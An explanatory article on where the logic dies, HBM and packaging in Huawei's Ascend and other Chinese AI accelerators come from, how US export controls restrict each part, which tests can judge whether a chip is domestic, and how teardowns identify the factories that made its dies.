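# Where the parts of China's AI accelerator chips come from, and how to judge whether a chip is domestic

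## What an AI accelerator is made of, and which parts the export controls restrict

An AI accelerator is a packaged chip built to train or run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the ones that most of the world uses. In China the best-known line is Huawei's Ascend, and Cambricon and smaller firms sell rivals. Since 2019 the US government has limited what these Chinese companies can buy. It first restricted the services of foreign chip factories, then advanced chips and the machines for making them, then the memory that goes inside an accelerator. Chinese firms have kept producing accelerators, some with processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

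An AI accelerator combines parts from several factories, often in several countries, so whether it counts as Chinese depends on which part one looks at. Each export control restricts a particular part.

### Inside the package

The research group Epoch AI points out that people use "chip" for both a die, which is a single piece of silicon, and a package, which is the finished device containing several dies.

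The logic die does the computing. Its speed depends on how many arithmetic units fit on it and how fast they run, so it depends largely on how small a factory can print transistors. No factory can print a die much larger than about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power put several side by side, as Nvidia does with two in Blackwell. Larger dies are also more likely to contain a defect that ruins them. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes Nvidia's logic dies. The Chinese candidate for this work is SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. By Epoch AI's figures, SMIC's densest process in mass production (N+3, a 7 nm-class process) fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin generation fits 224 million.

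High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the logic die and holds the data it works on. Each HBM stack usually has 8 or 12 memory dies, connected vertically by through-silicon vias, and a base die underneath that links the stack to the processor. *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, by the chip teardown firm TechInsights, describes a Micron stack with twelve 24-gigabit dies, or 36 gigabytes in all. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, SK Hynix of South Korea produced the first HBM in 2013 with the American chip designer AMD. It went into a graphics chip for video games before Nvidia adopted it for data centres in 2016. The later generations are HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4. Three companies dominate HBM production: SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron. The Chinese candidates to make it are CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, and XMC, a smaller manufacturer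 in Wuhan.

HBM needs more silicon per gigabyte than ordinary memory because its vias take up room that could have held memory cells. *Scaling the Memory Wall*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that one of SK Hynix's ordinary memory dies stores 85% more bits per square millimetre than the company's HBM3. A memory maker that converts a production line to HBM therefore gets fewer gigabytes out of each wafer, even before counting the stacks that fail in assembly.

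The memory stacks have to sit right next to the edge of the logic die so that each transfer takes less time and energy. Only two of the die's four edges are available, because the other two carry connections out of the package, so the memory has to be stacked vertically to fit. The logic dies and memory stacks sit on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with thousands of fine copper paths but no transistors. The interposer sits on the substrate, a small board that spreads this fine wiring out to contacts coarse enough for a normal circuit board.

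Joining these parts is called packaging. A bad joint at this late stage can waste good dies and good memory. TSMC packages Nvidia's accelerators itself, and specialists such as ASE and Amkor do similar work. China's main candidates for this work are JCET and Tongfu. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that both firms are also building capacity to stack memory dies for CXMT. The established memory makers do that step in-house.

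### Why bandwidth matters as much as arithmetic

A language model answers a question in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt at once, so it can use each number it fetches from memory in many calculations. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it must read the model's weights from memory again for each token.

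Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate text, because the chip has to read the model's weights for each token. If the weights fill 100 GB and the chip is serving one user, memory that delivers 1.6 TB/s can supply them 16 times a second, so the chip can write at most about 16 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic units are. At 4 TB/s, the limit is about 40. Operators reduce the problem by serving many users with each pass through the weights, but the chip also has to read stored data for each conversation, and that data grows as the conversation goes on.

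Those are the speeds of two Huawei chips, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, which share the same logic die. The PR, with 1.6 TB/s, is for prefill, and the DT, with 4 TB/s, is for memory-intensive work. According to Epoch AI, Huawei had plenty of slower memory at the start of 2026 but very little HBM, so it kept the HBM for the chip that needed it most.

### From Huawei's listing to the chip rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the branch of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, sets the controls. In May 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, a list of organisations to which controlled goods may not be sent without a licence. The listing cut Huawei off from American parts and software, but it mostly didn't cover chips made in Taiwan, and TSMC kept making Huawei's processors.

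The bureau closed that route in 2020 with a foreign direct product rule, which controls goods made abroad with US technology. The May version covered chips made to Huawei's own designs. An August revision extended it to almost any chip made in a factory with American tools, whoever designed it. The bureau has since written that one can presume every integrated circuit comes from a plant with at least one qualifying US tool, so very few chips fall outside a rule of that kind. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. The rule also affected memory makers, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, according to Stan (2026), in *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*. Huawei therefore needed a licence for both the foreign logic die and the foreign memory four years before any rule specifically targeted HBM. Other Chinese companies could still buy both.

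On 7 October 2022 the bureau extended its controls from one company to all of China. It required a licence for processors above a performance threshold, including those made abroad with US technology. Without a licence, TSMC cannot make a powerful accelerator for a Chinese firm. The bureau also required a licence for the machines that Chinese factories would need to make advanced chips, a rule aimed at SMIC and the memory makers.

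Chips just under the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. So a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the thresholds, and a companion rule expanded the list of restricted chipmaking machines. The bureau also added 13 Chinese entities involved in advanced chip development to the Entity List.

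These rules centre on "total processing performance", which is 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers). Advertised speeds already count a multiply-and-add as two operations, so the score is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 8,000. A data-centre processor with a score of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. Between 1,600 and 4,800, whether it needs one depends on its "performance density", roughly the score divided by the area of the logic dies. Below 1,600, these thresholds do not apply.

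### The memory rule of December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gave HBM its own entry on the US control list, 3A090.c. The bureau's stated reason was that Chinese accelerators relied on imported HBM, and cutting it off would slow China's efforts to build its own. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but sellers had until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions, and Chinese buyers stockpiled in the meantime.

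The entry controls memory stacks with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, whether or not they follow the industry's official HBM standard. This density is the stack's bandwidth divided by its footprint, using the package's figures instead if the stack comes in its own package. The bureau chose density over plain bandwidth so that designers could not avoid the limit by using more, smaller stacks. Ordinary memory has too little bandwidth for its size to be controlled, and so does LPDDR, the cheaper kind designed for phones and laptops. The law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that a foreign direct product rule extends the control to stacks made outside the United States, including Korean ones.

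Secondary sources disagree about whether the controls cover HBM2E, which matters because, according to Epoch AI, most of the Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled was HBM2E. Patel and colleagues describe controls on "anything more advanced than HBM2E", which would leave HBM2E uncontrolled. Covington labels the threshold "HBM2". The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* gives the limit as 3.3 GB/s per mm², but that figure comes from a licence exception in the rule.

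The export controls cover HBM2E. The rule's text nearly settles the question: "All HBM stacks currently in production exceed this threshold." Makers were still producing HBM2E in December 2024. An HBM2E stack delivers about 410 GB/s at its standard speed, so it would have to cover at least 205 mm², nearly double its actual size, to stay within the limit of 2 GB/s per mm². The Next Platform is confused about the limit, but it estimates HBM2E at between 3.7 and 4.6 and the older HBM2 at 3.1. Delivering an HBM2E stack to a Chinese buyer after 31 December 2024 without a licence or an applicable exception breached the rule.

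The licence requirement covers shipments to China and to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere else, and the bureau starts from a presumption of refusal. For foreign-owned companies operating in China, it starts from a presumption of approval. The exception that confused The Next Platform covers only stacks below 3.3, which on those estimates includes HBM2 but not HBM2E. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or an allied country, sell directly to the designer of the finished chip and ship directly to the packaging site. If the number of stacks returned inside finished packages differs from the number sent out by more than 1%, further shipments are blocked until someone explains the difference.

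According to a technical note, the entry does not cover HBM that shares a package with a logic die, so long as the "dominant function" of the whole package is processing. Whether the package is restricted then depends on the processor's score. The bureau reasoned that the danger lay in loose HBM, which a Chinese packager could join to a Chinese logic die, and that the existing chip rules already covered finished accelerators. Under the note, HBM attached to a logic die that only serves as its control interface still counts as HBM.

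Packaging HBM with a weak processor may have remained another legal way to export it to China. A processor that scores below 1,600 (under 200 trillion operations a second at 8 bits) meets none of the performance thresholds, no matter how much HBM sits beside it. Smugglers have reportedly used such processors to carry memory into China. Stan and others describe this as a gap in the rules, but the rules may already cover it. The note gives no numerical test for "dominant function", and one could well argue that a package has memory as its main purpose if nobody wants its processor.

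The December rule also targeted HBM made in China by changing the definition of an advanced memory factory. Factories that meet the definition lose access to controlled equipment. The old definition was based on the width of features on the die, so a manufacturer could avoid being classed as advanced while still stacking dies into HBM. The new one was based on the size of each memory cell and the number of bits per square millimetre. Six weeks later the bureau loosened both thresholds to cover more factories and added a third criterion, more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die, which applies almost only to HBM.

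### Checks on foundries, and the changes up to December 2026

The 2022 and 2023 rules were weak on logic dies because a contract factory often has to rely on its customer's account of what a die will do, and the customer may be a front for another company. Huawei obtained Ascend dies from TSMC during this period, in breach of the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued that January, reversed the burden of proof by presuming that any logic die made at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted data-centre processor unless a trusted party attests otherwise.

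That can happen in three ways. The bureau may have approved or authorised the designer. The factory may package the die itself, outside China, and attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, or an approved packaging company may attest to the same limit. Packages without HBM have a higher limit of 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The first list of approved packagers had 24 names, including TSMC, Samsung, ASE and Amkor. JCET and Tongfu are not on it, and companies with Chinese headquarters or parents cannot apply. The bureau had earlier treated 50 billion transistors together with HBM as a warning sign, but it found that smaller chips could also exceed the performance limits.

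Most changes since then concern whole chips and data centres. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of refusal for Nvidia's H200 and comparable processors. The bureau now considers applications for China case by case if the processor's performance score is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. A Chinese company may therefore be able to buy a complete H200 under licence, including its HBM, but still cannot buy the same memory separately.

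Other changes affect which buyers are restricted. A 2025 rule would have extended the restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, which matters for Huawei because it has so many related firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year in November 2025. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless renewed, so the restrictions on a purchase after that date may depend on whether it was. At the end of May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad also need licences, and it told Quartz (2026) that this had been required since 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also extended the deadline for chip designers to apply for approval under the foundry rule by more than eight months, to 31 December 2026.

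The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security presents it mainly as a measure against Chinese companies renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. It also formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government had declined to enforce. The part that directly affects logic dies narrows the ways in which factories and packagers can rebut the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorised. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists no change to the HBM entry among the main revisions, and the new data-centre control does not cover HBM.

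### The Ascend chips

Huawei's recent accelerators differ in the parts that these rules restrict. The 910B has one logic die, and the 910C has two of the same die, which gives it twice the memory and bandwidth. Huawei reduced the die size from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm² for the 950 generation, and Epoch AI thinks this was probably because SMIC could make smaller dies with fewer losses. The 950PR's memory is most likely LPDDR or something similar. Epoch AI's production estimates for the 950DT assume a version with 96 GB of memory instead of the full 144 GB.

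The 960DT is the least certain of the five. Stan describes it as Huawei's next flagship. The capacity and bandwidth below come from Huawei's September 2025 roadmap for the 960 generation as a whole, so the DT version may differ.

| Chip | Date | Logic dies | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 2023 | 1 | 64 GB, HBM | about 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 2 | 128 GB, HBM | 3.2 TB/s |
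| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 2 | 128 GB, probably not HBM | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | planned for late 2026 | 2 | 144 GB, HBM | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | late 2027 on the 2025 roadmap | unconfirmed | 288 GB planned, HBM | 9.6 TB/s planned |

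## Choosing a test of what counts as domestic

Someone who calls an Ascend chip domestic may mean only that Huawei designed it, or may be making the much stronger claim that China could keep making it if every foreign supplier stopped deliveries tomorrow. The table lists six tests that cover most of what people mean by the word, in order of difficulty for a Chinese accelerator. The order is only approximate, because a chip can fail an easier test and pass a harder one. For example, if an American company hired SMIC to make its processor, the chip would fail the designer test but pass the wafer test.

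| Test | A chip is domestic if... | Invented chip |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | a domestic company designed it | passes |
| Assembly | a plant in the country packaged it | passes |
| Wafer | a factory in the country fabricated its logic die | passes |
| Cost-share | a set share of its cost arose in the country | 55%, so the result depends on the set share |
| Component | every critical component comes from a factory in the country | fails |
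| Continuity | production could continue after all foreign supply stopped, machines and materials included | fails |

The last column applies the tests to a hypothetical chip from a Chinese designer, using made-up cost figures. Memory makes up 45% of the chip's cost, the logic die 30%, packaging 15% and everything else 10%. The memory is Korean and the rest is Chinese, so the domestic cost share is 30 + 15 + 10 = 55%. The seller could truthfully call the chip Chinese on three different grounds, but couldn't make more once its Korean memory ran out.

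### The designer and the packaging plant

The designer test suits people who care more about companies than factories, such as investors and analysts who track market share. It is also easy to apply, since the designer's name is on the product. Data-centre operators have reason to use it too, because the designer writes the software needed to run models on the chip, and an operator that has adapted its models to one company's software cannot easily move them to another's.

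The test doesn't show where any part of the chip came from. It counts the processors that TSMC once made for Huawei as Chinese, just as it counts a chip made by SMIC. Nvidia's accelerators count as American in the same way, although most of them come from TSMC's plants in Taiwan and would fail an American version of the assembly and wafer tests, as is normal in this industry.

The assembly test appeals to local governments that want factory jobs and to sellers who need to list a Chinese address on a form. Packaging an accelerator is difficult, so a chip that passes reflects industrial skill. But a chip can pass even if every die in it is foreign. For example, a Chinese plant can package together a Taiwanese logic die and Korean memory from a stockpile.

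### The wafer test and Chinese customs

Analysts who want to know whether the controls on Chinese chip factories are working tend to use the wafer test, because those controls are meant to limit the fabrication of logic dies. Customs officers also use a version of this test.

In April 2025 China raised tariffs on American goods, and importers had to work out which chips were American. Until then they had often gone by the product label, and the criteria were loose, according to TMTPost's *China Introduces New Rules on Chip Origin Certification* (2025). On 11 April the China Semiconductor Industry Association issued an urgent notice recommending that importers declare the location of the wafer factory as a chip's origin, whether or not the chip has been packaged. SMM's *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025) reproduces the notice in English.

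The reasoning comes from general customs law. If a product was made in several countries, its origin is the country where the "last substantial transformation" took place. Normally that is the last step that moved the product into a different four-digit tariff category. Fabrication counts as a transformation because a blank silicon wafer and a finished circuit belong to different categories. Packaging does not, since a bare die and a packaged chip both fall under 8542, the category for integrated circuits.

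TrendForce's *China's New Chip Origin Rules Could Benefit Qualcomm, AMD* (2025) explains that under this rule, AMD and Qualcomm could escape the Chinese tariffs because TSMC makes the chips they design in the United States. Intel and Texas Instruments could not escape them on the chips they make in American factories. The rule applies to wafer factories in the United States whatever the manufacturer's nationality, and a list of them by the Chinese trade news site 集微网 includes two of TSMC's and two of Samsung's. Under the same rule, a logic die that TSMC makes in Taiwan for Huawei is a Taiwanese import, whoever designed it, because Taiwan is a separate customs territory.

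The notice is of limited use for defining a domestic chip. It is a trade association's recommendation on how to apply customs law, and it covers only goods that cross the border. Customs officers do not have to determine the origin of a chip that SMIC makes and a Chinese data centre installs.

The notice is also written as if every chip comes from one wafer. An accelerator's logic and memory dies come from different factories but share a tariff category, so joining them does not count as a transformation. The association gave no guidance on which wafer determines the chip's origin. When the tariff category doesn't reflect a real transformation, customs law lets officials consider the share of value added in a country or which operation gave the product its essential character. There is a fair case for calling the invented chip Chinese on either basis. Under the wafer test, only the logic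 die counts, which avoids the difficulty but leaves out the most expensive part of that chip.

### Cost shares and government purchasing

Finance ministries like cost shares because they can attach a price preference to a number. China has had an official standard for domestic products in government procurement since 1 January 2026. 国务院办公厅 (2025), the general office of China's cabinet, set three conditions:

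1. Production takes place in China. Manufacturing, processing or assembly there must turn materials or components into a new product with a new name and use. Labelling, painting and packing for transport are not enough.
2. Components made in China account for a set share of the product's cost.
3. For certain products, key components come from China, or key steps in production take place there.

These correspond fairly closely to the assembly, cost-share and component tests, but at the start only the first condition applied. The finance ministry has five years from January 2026 to set the cost shares product by product, and each new requirement comes with a transition period of three to five years. Until a share takes effect for a product, production in China is enough. In December 2025 the finance and industry ministries had not yet drawn up the shares, according to their guidance, 财政部、工业和信息化部's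 *关于贯彻落实《国务院办公厅关于在政府采购中实施本国产品标准及相关政策的通知》的意见* (2025). Anyone judging a particular tender would need to check whether the finance ministry has since set a share for chips.

Under the first condition alone, the invented chip probably counts as domestic. Its packager turns a processor and some memory into an accelerator, which has a new name and a new use. The Chinese word for the excluded packing, 包装, means wrapping, while chip packaging is 封装. The standard does not mention chips specifically, so this is a reading of its general wording. On the same reading, a chip whose logic die came from TSMC would also count as domestic, as would a server that a Chinese factory assembles around Nvidia processors, unless some other rule excludes them.

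Buyers also cannot use the designer test, because the standard forbids them to name a brand or to discriminate by a company's ownership or a brand's place of registration. The ministries' guidance treats bonded zones, where foreign parts can enter duty-free, as part of China.

*关于贯彻落实政府采购本国产品标准及政策有关事项的通知* (2026), a notice from Shanghai's finance bureau and economy commission, defines an imported product as one that has cleared Chinese customs and comes from outside the customs territory. A product that is not an import under this definition can still fail the domestic standard, in which case it gets no preference in government procurement. So a supplier who says that a chip is "not imported" has not shown that it is domestic.

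Under the preference, the buyer deducts 20% from the price of a domestic product when comparing bids. If a domestic server costs 120,000 yuan and a foreign one 100,000, the buyer treats the domestic bid as 96,000, so the domestic server wins on price. The buyer still pays 120,000. A domestic product can cost up to 25% more than a foreign one before it loses on price. When a bid contains several products, the deduction applies to the whole bid as long as domestic products make up at least 80% of its cost, so it can cover some foreign equipment too.

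Suppliers certify all this themselves by signing a declaration, and the buyer may not ask for further proof. Officials look at purchase contracts and production records only if there is a complaint or an inspection, although a false declaration carries legal penalties. 张家港瑞晶半导体有限公司's *关于符合本国产品标准的声明函* (2026), a declaration from a chip supplier in Jiangsu province, covers 25 wafers from SMIC on an old 110 nm process. The supplier declared that components made in China account for at least 90% of the cost, and named mask-making as the key step that takes place there. Suppliers may leave the percentage blank until the ministry has set one, so the 90% is the supplier's own entry and doesn't show that an official threshold exists. A similar declaration for an accelerator would be weak evidence of where its memory came from.

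Even a strict threshold might miss foreign memory because of how the standard adds up costs. The parts that directly make up a product are its first-level components, and the parts of those are its second-level components. The standard normally counts the full cost of a second-level component as domestic if it was made in China, and none of it otherwise.

Suppose a Chinese company builds a server in which the invented chips account for 70% of the cost and everything else is Chinese. The calculation covers only two levels of components, the circuit boards and then the packaged chips, so it doesn't count the memory inside the chips separately. If the chips count as made in China, the server's domestic share is 100%. Excluding the Korean memory would lower it to 68.5%. If officials decided that the chips were not made in China, the share would be 30%.

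For a chip sold on its own, it is unclear whether packaging belongs in the domestic total, because the standard counts the cost of components and packaging is arguably a process. If officials excluded packaging from that total but kept it in the overall cost, the invented chip would score 40% instead of 55%.

Cost is also an odd measure of dependence on foreign suppliers, because prices can change while the chip stays the same. If Korean memory doubled in price, the invented chip's domestic share would fall from 55% to 38%. If the Chinese factory got worse at making the logic die, so that each working die cost twice as much, the share would rise to 65%. Stockpiles distort the figure too, since the standard relies on accounts and purchase records. A company that had bought its memory years earlier at half the current price would report 71%.

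### Critical components and continued production

A manufacturer that can't get memory can't finish its chips, whether memory is 45% of the cost or 5%. A cost-share test misses this because it measures a foreign part only by its share of the cost. The component test accounts for it by requiring every critical component to come from a factory in the country. That makes it the best test for judging how the present export controls affect Chinese output, because the scarcest part limits how many chips a company can finish.

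Someone has to decide which components are critical. For an AI accelerator, the list must include the logic die and the memory, and it should include the interposer in designs that need one. It should leave out ordinary capacitors that dozens of factories sell. A seller who writes the list can pass the test by leaving memory off. The test should also check where the memory dies were made, not just the finished memory. If a Chinese plant stacks Korean dies into HBM, the stack is Chinese under the assembly test, but the dies, which China had trouble making, are still Korean.

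A designer can also pass the test by replacing foreign HBM with slower memory from a Chinese factory. A claim that a chip contains only Chinese components should therefore include the chip's memory bandwidth.

The third condition of the procurement standard could become an official component test if the finance ministry names memory as a key component of accelerators. The condition depends on the factory's location, regardless of who owns it. SK Hynix makes ordinary memory in the Chinese city of Wuxi, so a die from that plant would count as Chinese.

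It might not count for much under the continuity test, because a Korean company could withdraw its engineers or lose its licence to bring in new machines. This test is for people planning for a complete cut-off: the Chinese government and its armed forces, and foreign officials considering tighter controls. It covers everything a factory needs to keep running, including machines, spare parts, chemicals and design software. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2024), which cited people with knowledge of the matter, SMIC used American machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research to make a 7 nm phone chip for Huawei in 2023. A chip can therefore pass the wafer test even if its factory depends on foreign equipment.

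The continuity test has its own weakness, because it requires a forecast and nobody can settle it by examining a chip. A factory with two years of spare parts can continue for two years, perhaps at falling volume, so the test needs a period and a production rate, such as three years at half of SMIC's current wafer output. Without those figures the test is too strict to be of much use, since no country, including the United States, currently makes advanced accelerators entirely with its own machines and materials.

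### The guidance for state-funded data centres

In November 2025 Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese government had told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only "domestically-made" AI chips (republished by Free Malaysia Today as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them.

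The government has not published the directive, as Tom's Hardware noted, so its definition of a domestic chip isn't public. Press reports don't settle the definition, because their wording varies. Another story that week, also citing Reuters, referred to "domestically developed" chips. Taken literally, "made" suggests the assembly or wafer test, and "developed" suggests the designer test. A Chinese-designed accelerator with a logic die from TSMC would count as domestically developed but might not count as domestically made.

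The designer test is more likely in practice. Press reports describe the effects by company, with Nvidia, AMD and Intel losing business and Huawei, Cambricon and Enflame (a smaller Chinese designer) gaining it. A project manager can quickly check the brand of an installed chip, but finding out who made its dies may require laboratory analysis. The wafer test would also have forced projects to sort Huawei's chips by the factory that made their dies, and the reports don't mention any such sorting. This is an inference from press coverage, and the directive could contain a stricter definition.

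If it is right, a server that a Chinese factory assembles around Nvidia chips could earn a 20% price preference as a domestic product under the procurement standard's interim rule, even though the guidance would bar it from a state-funded data centre. To interpret "approved for government use", a reader therefore needs to know which rule the approval came from.

### "Free of US components"

Huawei launched its Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor in the Mate XT 2 folding phone on 7 September 2026 (People's Daily Online, *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*, 2026). Eight days later, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made* (Amir, 2026) reported the company's statement that the chip contained no US-made components. A chip could fit that description and still be full of Korean, Taiwanese and Japanese parts, so the statement does not show that the chip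 is wholly Chinese. The invented accelerator fits the description, even though Korean memory makes up 45% of its cost.

It is unclear what counts as a "component" of a phone processor. An accelerator has memory stacks and an interposer that can be listed separately, but a phone processor is mostly logic. The statement may therefore refer to the processor's design, whose main blocks carry Huawei's own names. Bertonzin (2026), in *Huawei desafia os EUA com novo chip top para celular*, gives a broader version of the statement, that the chip contains no American technology, but cautions that the factories that make it may still use foreign equipment.

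The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Huawei випустила новий чип і каже, що в ньому немає жодного компонента* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis as saying that SMIC made the previous generation of Huawei's phone chips with Dutch lithography machines from ASML and American equipment from Applied Materials and Lam Research, which it bought before the controls of October 2022. The article also reports that Huawei representatives made a similar statement about the Mate 30 Pro phone in 2019, which journalists and independent researchers soon found to be untrue. The 2026 statement may still be true, but this history is a reason to wait for someone to open the chip before relying on it.

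Huawei has also made the stronger claim. In December 2024 Richard Yu, who runs its consumer business, told an audience at a Shenzhen school that the company had achieved 100% domestic production of the chips in its Mate 70 phone, according to GizChina's *Huawei Mate 70 is 100% Made of Chinese Components, Claims CEO* (2024). This claim is about China, and a teardown can check it part by part. It does not cover the machines in the factories, and in late September 2026 Yu told reporters that Huawei still faced constraints, as AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026) reported. Neither claim applies to the Ascend line, because phone processors do not use HBM, the part of an accelerator that Chinese companies have had the most trouble replacing.

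### Why US-content thresholds don't help

American export law contains percentages that look like a ready-made cost-share test. Under its "de minimis" rule, a product made abroad comes under US control if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value for most destinations, including China, or more than 10% for a few embargoed countries. For some sensitive goods, any amount of controlled American content is enough.

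The rule is meant to determine whether the US government has authority over a foreign product when somebody ships it. It treats Korean and Chinese parts alike because neither is American. The invented chip has no American content. If its memory came from a factory in the United States instead of Korea, American content would rise to 45% of the cost, and the Chinese share would still be 55%. The rule also measures content against the value of the finished product, which includes the seller's profit. If the chip sold for twice what it cost to make, the same American memory would be 22.5% of its value, which is below the 25% limit.

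A chip with no American content can also fall under US export controls through the foreign direct product rules, as Korean HBM does. A low US-content figure therefore doesn't establish whether a chip is Chinese or whether its maker can legally keep buying the parts.

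## Taking a chip apart to find out who made it

Several of the tests in the previous section depend on which factory made a die, but a company's own statement about this is weak evidence. The direct way to find out is to open the chip. TechInsights, based in Ottawa, has opened three of Huawei's accelerators: the original Ascend 910, the 910B and the 910C. SemiAnalysis has built a rival laboratory in Oregon.

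Only short accounts of accelerator teardowns are public, but one of Huawei's phone chips is much better documented. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) gives SemiAnalysis's measurements of the Kirin 9030, the processor in the Mate 80 phones. A laboratory would take much the same steps with an accelerator, so the phone chip is a good worked example.

### Getting hold of a chip

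Accelerators are harder to obtain than phones, which anyone can buy. They go into servers for data centres, so a laboratory has to find a reseller or a customer willing to part with one, and taking it apart destroys it. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* examined an original Ascend 910, a chip from 2019, taken from a Huawei plug-in card called the Atlas 300T. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had received a 910C and finished its first analyses, but it did not name the supplier.

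China has since made samples harder to get. On 9 October 2025, six days after the press reported what TechInsights had found in the 910C, the commerce ministry put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity list". People and organisations in China may not do business with the 14 foreign entities listed that day, including by sending them data, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025). A Chinese data-centre operator who sent TechInsights a worn-out Ascend chip would presumably break that order.

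The ministry accused the listed companies of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan and of helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese firms. Most of the others are defence contractors, and Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* suggests that TechInsights was listed for its work on Huawei. The article also notes that the company can probably still take apart whatever it acquires outside China. TechInsights published its first analysis of the Kirin 9030 two months after the listing, so the order did not cut it off from new Huawei phones, though it may have cut it off from accelerators.

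### X-rays, memory and markings

The laboratory X-rays the package before opening it. Computed tomography combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture, which shows how many dies there are, how big they are and how they connect. In the Kirin 9030, the memory sits in its own package on top of the processor, with eight dies in two stacks of four. In an accelerator, the HBM stacks would appear beside the logic die.

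The outlines of the dies in a package can mislead on their own, because some dies may be dummies that do no work. The original Ascend 910 package contains a compute die, an input/output die, four memory stacks and two dummy dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*.

The size of a memory die is a first clue to its maker. Some of the Mate 80 phones that SemiAnalysis opened had 16 GB of memory split across eight dies, or 16 gigabits per die. CXMT's G4 process stores about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre, so a 16-gigabit CXMT die should cover about 53 mm². The die dimensions in the X-ray were consistent with that area.

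Next, technicians remove the memory and read the markings on the packages and dies. In the 12 GB version of the Kirin 9030 Pro, Ahmad and Wagner identified the dies as Samsung's K4L2E165YD, a 12-gigabit LPDDR5X chip. Eight of those make 12 GB, so the part number is consistent with the X-ray. Some units of the 16 GB version had CXMT memory and others had Samsung memory.

The CXMT package carried a date code for week 45 of 2025, in early November. The code gives the week of packaging, so the dies inside may be somewhat older, but they were clearly made recently. The Samsung memory can be dated roughly from its manufacturing process, a generation that Samsung has shipped in volume since 2022. Huawei has needed a licence for foreign memory since 2020, so the Samsung dies are very unlikely to have come from stock it built up before then. Nothing printed on them shows who sold them to Huawei.

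Markings work well for memory because Samsung and CXMT make the memory they design, so identifying the product also identifies the manufacturer. Logic dies are harder because the designer and the manufacturer are usually different companies, and the codes belong to the designer. One example is the Kirin 9020, the previous phone chip from Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9020 (Huawei Mate 70 Series, N+2) Floorplan Analysis* describes a die labelled WH231203 inside a package labelled Hi36C0-GFCV110, and neither code contains SMIC's name.

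A country of origin on the package doesn't help much either. TechInsights' *Kunpeng 920 Huawei SROCV120 And ROCV135CS Advanced Packaging Quick Look Analysis* covers two versions of a Huawei server processor that contain the same silicon dies but were packaged in different countries, using different techniques. The country of packaging is enough for the assembly test, but the wafer test requires examining the die.

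### Photographing the die

Under a microscope, a bare logic die shows its processor cores, caches and memory interfaces as separate blocks. An analyst who knows a company's earlier designs can often recognise a chip from this layout. For example, Huawei never disclosed which processor is in its basic Pura 80 phone, but TechInsights identified it from the silicon (*Huawei Pura 80 Teardown*).

A photograph of a die is much better evidence of who designed it than of who made it. An independent analyst who posts as Kurnalsalts published pictures of the compute dies in the Ascend 910 and 910B. The 910 die measures 456 mm² and has 32 cores. The 910B die measures 666 mm² and seems to have only 25, so it uses nearly twice as much area per core. Tom's Hardware attributed the 910B die to SMIC and suggested that it might be larger because SMIC's process is much less dense than TSMC's. It also mentioned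 that Huawei might have greatly enlarged the cores, but called this unlikely.

TechInsights then found a TSMC die in a 910B. If that die had the same layout as the one in the photographs, SMIC's process can't explain its size, and the "unlikely" explanation was correct. Alternatively, both factories may have made 910B dies, and each attribution may be correct for the chip it describes. The photographs can't show which is true because they show the area of each block but not the size of its transistors.

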